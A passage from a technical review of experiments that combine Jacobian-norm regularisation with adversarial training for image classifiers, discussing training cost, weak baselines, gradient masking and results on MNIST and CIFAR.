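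Certified networks guarantee robustness but have lower clean accuracy. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists a clean accuracy of 47.8 per cent on CIFAR-100 for SLL X-Large, an earlier Lipschitz network with 236 million parameters, while the WideResNet that Tsyganov and colleagues trained with the Frobenius penalty reached 75.7 per cent. But SLL X-Large is provably correct on 22.2 per cent of test images for every ℓ2 perturbation up to 108/255. Since a CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 input values, this covers every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 1.95/255. At almost the same limit, 2/255, the best Jacobian penalty in the four-norm comparison left 14.5 per cent accuracy, which is below that guaranteed minimum even though the attack was weak, with only two steps of PGD.

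## Experiments that combine the penalty with adversarial training

A network can be trained with both methods at once, because the Jacobian penalty adds a term to the loss and adversarial training changes the inputs on which the loss is computed. Several papers report that networks trained with both methods are more robust than networks trained with either one alone, but most of these papers use weak forms of adversarial training for the comparison.

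### The combined objective

On a batch B, the combined loss is

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\Big[L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|J(x+s)\|_F^2\Big],$$

where δ is the perturbation that the attack finds for x, and s sets the point at which the program measures the slopes. With s = 0, the penalty applies at the clean input, and with s = δ, at the perturbed one.

Whether the penalty is applied at the clean or the perturbed input can matter a lot. The earlier one-dimensional network is flat at the training example and steep just beyond it. For τ = 0.01, its squared Jacobian norm is zero at x = 0 and 5,000 at x = 0.02, where the label changes. A penalty at the clean input has no effect on that boundary, but a penalty at the perturbed input does if the attack reaches the steep part.

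Jakubovitz and Giryes got their best results by applying the penalty at the original inputs. They also tried perturbed inputs and points where the norm is largest, but they give no figures for these and leave the explanation to future work. One possible reason is that perturbed inputs lie close to the decision boundary, where the logits have to change quickly to separate the classes.

In a third design, Jakubovitz and Giryes train the classifier ordinarily and add the penalty only when fine-tuning it, with or without perturbed examples.

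### One training step and its cost

With a k-step PGD attack and one random projection, a training step goes as follows:

1. The program runs the attack. Each of the k steps takes a forward pass and a backward pass to the input.
2. It computes the logits and the loss at x + δ, treating δ as a constant from here on.
3. It draws a random vector v and computes vJ with one backward pass. A penalty at the perturbed input can reuse the logits from step 2, whereas a penalty at the clean input needs another forward pass.
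4. It differentiates the loss and the penalty with respect to the weights. For the penalty, this is a second differentiation.

PGD training alone takes k + 1 forward and k + 1 backward passes. The penalty adds one backward pass, the second differentiation, and possibly one forward pass, whatever the value of k.

In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) report that a training epoch on CIFAR-10 took 267 seconds with one attack step and 704 seconds with seven. If every attack step takes equally long, each one adds about 73 seconds to an ordinary epoch of about 194. Hoffman and colleagues found that the penalty adds 0.3 to 1 times the duration of an ordinary training step. At these ratios, adding the penalty to seven-step PGD training would increase training time by 8 to 28 per cent, about as much as one to three more attack steps. A fair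 comparison would therefore give those extra steps to the network trained without the penalty.

### A weak adversarial baseline

Hoffman and colleagues compared the Jacobian penalty with adversarial training on MNIST, using weight decay and dropout in every network. Under both PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks, accuracy was higher with the penalty alone than with adversarial training alone, and highest with both. They plot the results as curves and give no table.

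The adversarial training used one-step FGSM, with an amplitude drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.01 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The PGD test moved pixels in steps of 1/255 and allowed a total change of 32/255, or about 0.125, which is 12.5 times the largest perturbation in training and 25 times the average one. By its third step, the attack could exceed the range used in training. Adversarial training usually uses a limit of 0.3, which is larger than even the limit in the PGD test.

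With perturbations this small, adversarial training should be fairly close to its first-order approximation, a loss-gradient penalty. Under that approximation, the baseline adds on average 0.005 times the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, a weak penalty that shrinks further as the network becomes confident. The experiment therefore compares a logit penalty at a well-chosen weight with a weak loss-gradient penalty. It does not show that the Jacobian penalty beats adversarial training at a realistic strength, although Wu and Li later cite the penalty as outperforming "an adversarial training defense" without mentioning the size of the perturbations.

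The gain from combining the methods is also hard to interpret. Robustness generally rose with λ in the sweep by Hoffman and colleagues, so the penalty alone might have produced the same gain with a larger λ. A test of whether adversarial training contributes something different would compare the combination with the penalty alone at its best λ, not just at λ = 0.01.

On CIFAR-10, with the same λ and FGSM amplitudes, adding the penalty to adversarial training still helped against the Carlini–Wagner attack, but results against PGD were mixed at perturbations large enough to cause many errors. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the mixed results may be an artefact of PGD, a simple search that overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The penalty may smooth the loss and make PGD's search more effective, in which case the combined network would look worse only because the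 attack worked better on it.

This explanation fits the Carlini–Wagner results, but Hoffman and colleagues did not test it by running PGD for longer or from several random starts. The Carlini–Wagner attack is not a reliable check either, since for some images it failed to fool ResNet-18 at any distance. If the explanation is right, gradient masking inflated the PGD accuracy of the networks trained without the penalty, and the same bias could affect other PGD comparisons in this area.

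### Fine-tuning a trained network

Jakubovitz and Giryes tested their networks mainly with DeepFool. This attack treats the logits as linear, uses the distance formula to find the nearest decision boundary, moves the image there, and repeats until the label changes. The reported measure is the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image, averaged over the test set. The table gives this ratio in per cent, first without and then with adversarial training.

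| Penalty | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.67 → 22.38 | 1.21 → 1.23 | 0.61 → 1.23 |
| Loss-gradient | 23.43 → 23.49 | 1.43 → 2.17 | 0.76 → 1.45 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 29.03 → 32.38 | 2.08 → 4.04 | – |
| Jacobian | 34.24 → 36.29 | 3.42 → 6.03 | 1.55 → 3.34 |

Combining the Jacobian penalty with adversarial training gave the largest distance on every dataset and changed clean accuracy by about one point or less. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training added almost nothing on its own but added 2.61 points when combined with the penalty.

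A larger λ would not have matched the combination of the penalty and adversarial training. In a sweep over ten penalty weights on MNIST, the distance for the penalty alone peaked at 34.24 per cent. In a similar sweep on CIFAR-10, it peaked at 4.83 per cent, with clean accuracy down to 86.30 per cent. The combination reached 6.03 per cent on CIFAR-10, with 88.49 per cent clean accuracy. These results are the best evidence in these papers that the two methods can complement each other, although they come from one attack and Jakubovitz and Giryes do not report how much results varied between training runs.

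The MNIST gain, from 34.24 to 36.29, is less certain because it is smaller than the variation between training settings. When the share of perturbed examples in each batch varied from 10 to 50 per cent, the distance for the penalty combined with adversarial training ranged from 34.32 to 37.14 without a clear trend.

For adversarial training alone, the same test gave 23.73 per cent with a tenth of the batch perturbed and 18.74 with half of it perturbed, which is below the 20.67 of the undefended network. The training was clearly not working as intended, since more adversarial examples made the network less robust. The perturbed examples in this test came from DeepFool, which stops as soon as the label changes, so an undefended network trains only on very small perturbations. This may also explain the large joint effect on CIFAR-10, if those networks were also trained on DeepFool examples.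 The penalty moves the boundary outwards, so DeepFool has to go farther to cross it and the network trains on larger perturbations.

Average Jacobian norms on MNIST, measured at the original test images and at the images DeepFool perturbed, give some idea of what each method changes.

| Training | Norm at original images | Norm at perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.188 |
| Adversarial | 0.141 | 0.143 |
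| Jacobian penalty | 0.032 | 0.055 |
| Both | 0.030 | 0.055 |

The values are far below the 32.9 that Hoffman and colleagues found for an unregularised MNIST network, so the two papers probably scale the norm differently and only the ratios are informative. Adversarial training reduces the slope near the boundary and leaves it unchanged at the original image. The penalty reduces both, but less near the boundary. Adding adversarial training to the penalty hardly changes either norm, so any extra distance must come from a larger score gap or from slopes elsewhere on the path.

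Adding the Jacobian penalty in a second, fine-tuning stage improved the MNIST results slightly, giving a distance of 34.24 per cent and a clean accuracy of 98.44 per cent, compared with 32.89 and 98.35 when the penalty applied from the start. The other two penalties improved by similar amounts under the two-stage schedule. But the main MNIST comparison uses the two-stage result for the Jacobian penalty and one-stage results for the other two, which slightly exaggerates the Jacobian penalty's advantage. When all three use the two-stage schedule, its distance is still larger than the Cross-Lipschitz penalty's, at 34.24 per cent compared with 29.99.

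Jakubovitz and Giryes also used FGSM and JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by large amounts. Combining the Jacobian penalty with adversarial training gave the best results under FGSM on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Under JSMA on MNIST, the loss-gradient penalty did better than the Jacobian penalty, which they attribute to the choice of norm. If an attacker changes n pixels by A each, the ℓ2 length is |A|√n, so a defence built around ℓ2 distance offers less protection when n is small and A is large. They did not test PGD.

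### Gradients that look like images

Chan and colleagues' method, JARN, trains a classifier's input gradients to resemble the image instead of controlling their size. Adversarially trained networks tend to have gradients that visibly resemble the image, and Chan and colleagues asked whether training for that resemblance would also produce robustness. They use "Jacobian" to mean the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

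JARN is modelled on generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. A small adaptor network converts the classifier's loss gradient into an image. A discriminator learns to distinguish these converted gradients from training images, while the classifier learns both to label its inputs and to produce gradients that, once converted, the discriminator classifies as training images. Chan and colleagues also add uniform noise to the inputs and apply the method only in the last quarter of training.

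The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 94.0 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 19.7 | 7.5 |
| Double backpropagation | 95.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| JARN | 93.9 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 27.6 | 15.5 |
| One-step adversarial | 91.7 | 94.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| JARN and one-step adversarial | 84.8 | 65.7 | 60.1 | 51.8 | 46.7 |
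| Seven-step PGD | 87.3 | 56.2 | 55.5 | 47.3 | 45.9 |

One-step adversarial training fails completely here. Its accuracy is higher under FGSM than on clean images and vanishes under PGD, a pattern typical of gradient masking. With JARN added, the same one-step attack produces a network that is as accurate under the 20-step attack as one trained with seven-step PGD, and training takes 294 seconds per epoch instead of 704. This suggests that gradient regularisation may keep a one-step training attack from failing. However, Chan and colleagues report no run with one-step training and uniform noise but without the discriminator, so the noise could account for part of the improvement.

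The combined network's lead over the PGD-trained network is also unlikely to last under a longer attack. The lead shrank from 4.5 points at ten steps to 0.8 points at 20, as the combined network lost 5.1 points and the PGD-trained one lost 1.4. The combined network's clean accuracy is also 2.5 points lower.

Chan and colleagues checked for gradient masking with transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples made for another network. Both JARN networks were more accurate against these than against direct PGD attacks, as expected without masking. But they did not use a gradient-free attack, which was needed to check one of their MNIST results. A network trained with JARN alone, without adversarial examples, kept 98.1 per cent accuracy under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3, only 0.7 points below its clean accuracy.

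Their theoretical argument is also weak. It relies on a theorem by Etmann and colleagues that bounds the first-order distance to the boundary from above by the alignment between image and gradient, plus a further term. Better alignment raises this bound but need not increase the distance. The adaptor weakens the argument further, because only the converted gradient has to resemble an image.

Double backpropagation, the method in the table most similar to the Jacobian penalty, gave no protection against PGD attacks of ten or more steps. Its clean accuracy was higher than the 95.0 per cent of ordinary training, so the penalty weight may have been low. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a much stronger loss-gradient penalty on ImageNet, and it provided robustness even against AutoAttack.

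*Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Improved and Interpretable Adversarial Defense* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces J-SIGR, a method that regularises both the size and the appearance of gradients. It aims to make a network robust and its gradients useful for interpreting predictions. Training starts from a pretrained network. Each step computes the Jacobian norm at the clean input and a saliency map, a gradient image of the pixels that most affect the prediction, at the input with Gaussian noise added. Both regularisation terms have a weight of 0.5.

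Liu and colleagues report better robustness to transferred attacks. Their algorithm, J-SIGR, adds random noise to the image and has no attack step, so it is closer to noise training with a penalty than to the combined objective above. Their adversarial training baseline uses one-step FGSM, so their results don't show how J-SIGR compares with PGD training.

Their justification for the Jacobian term also has the inequality the wrong way round. They claim that the squared Jacobian norm is an upper bound on the first-order distance to the boundary. If that were true, shrinking the norm would lower the limit on robustness. The claim is false, because scaling down all the logits shrinks the norm without moving the boundary. The valid inequality, which Jakubovitz and Giryes also prove, is a lower bound on the distance, with the norm in the denominator.

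### Too strong a penalty

Too large a penalty weight harms a network even with adversarial training. Walker and colleagues used adversarial training in their MNIST experiment, and performance still fell sharply once the penalty pushed the Jacobians to zero.

The reason is easiest to see in a ReLU network without biases, where f(x) = J(x)x. If the Jacobian at an example is zero, all its logits are zero, and the network gives every class the same probability. With biases, the offset could still separate the logits, but weight decay limits how far. Since the adversarial loss depends on the same logits, it rises along with the clean loss.

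Robustness can decline well before the collapse. In the MNIST sweep by Jakubovitz and Giryes, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 98.44 to 95.24 per cent and the DeepFool distance from 34.24 to 33.48. On CIFAR-10, both measures also fell between λ = 2 and λ = 5. Adding the penalty to adversarial training therefore requires tuning λ again, because the value that suits the penalty alone may be too high.

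### When the methods add to each other

For small perturbations, the first-order form of the combined loss with an ℓ2 attack is

$$L+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|J\|_F^2 .$$

Both added terms penalise slopes, so they overlap most on examples where the network has low confidence, but they treat confidence differently. In the three-class example with ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the adversarial term is 0.032 and the Jacobian penalty is 0.030. Tripling all the logits lowers the sum of the first two terms from 0.202 to 0.004, so adversarial training alone favours the larger scale. With the penalty included, tripling the logits raises the total from 0.232 to 0.274, so the combined loss favours the original scale. The margin is the same at both scales, so here the penalty changes the network's confidence without adding robustness.

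The penalty is more likely to help when the training attack is weak. A one-step attack finds nearly the worst perturbation only if the gradient stays almost constant over the distance of the step. If the penalty keeps the gradient small throughout that region, the gradient can also vary less, and the attack becomes more accurate. JARN's result with one-step training and Hoffman and colleagues' explanation of their CIFAR-10 results both fit this idea. But JARN does not penalise the norm, so it is still a conjecture that the Jacobian penalty would help one-step training in the same way.

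Strong PGD training reduces how much the penalty can add. Roth and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were already close to linear up to the ε used in training. The penalty can also reduce how much adversarial training adds. In Wu and Li's MNIST experiment, the penalty alone left almost no errors under attack on the training images, so adversarial training at the same ε would have few mistakes to correct, although it could still increase the score gaps.

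The methods might also complement each other across perturbation sizes. Chan and colleagues trained PGD networks at 8/255 and at 12/255, and each did better than the other near the perturbation limit it was trained with. The Jacobian penalty has no such limit, so it could help at sizes or in norms that the training attack does not cover.

These experiments don't show how much the Jacobian penalty adds to strong adversarial training. Hoffman and colleagues combined the penalty with weak adversarial training, as did Jakubovitz and Giryes. Both papers, and the one by Chan and colleagues, appeared before AutoAttack. A more convincing experiment would train networks with and without the penalty for the same amount of time, using multi-step PGD at the ε used in testing and a tuned λ. It would then compare the networks under AutoAttack at equal clean accuracy.
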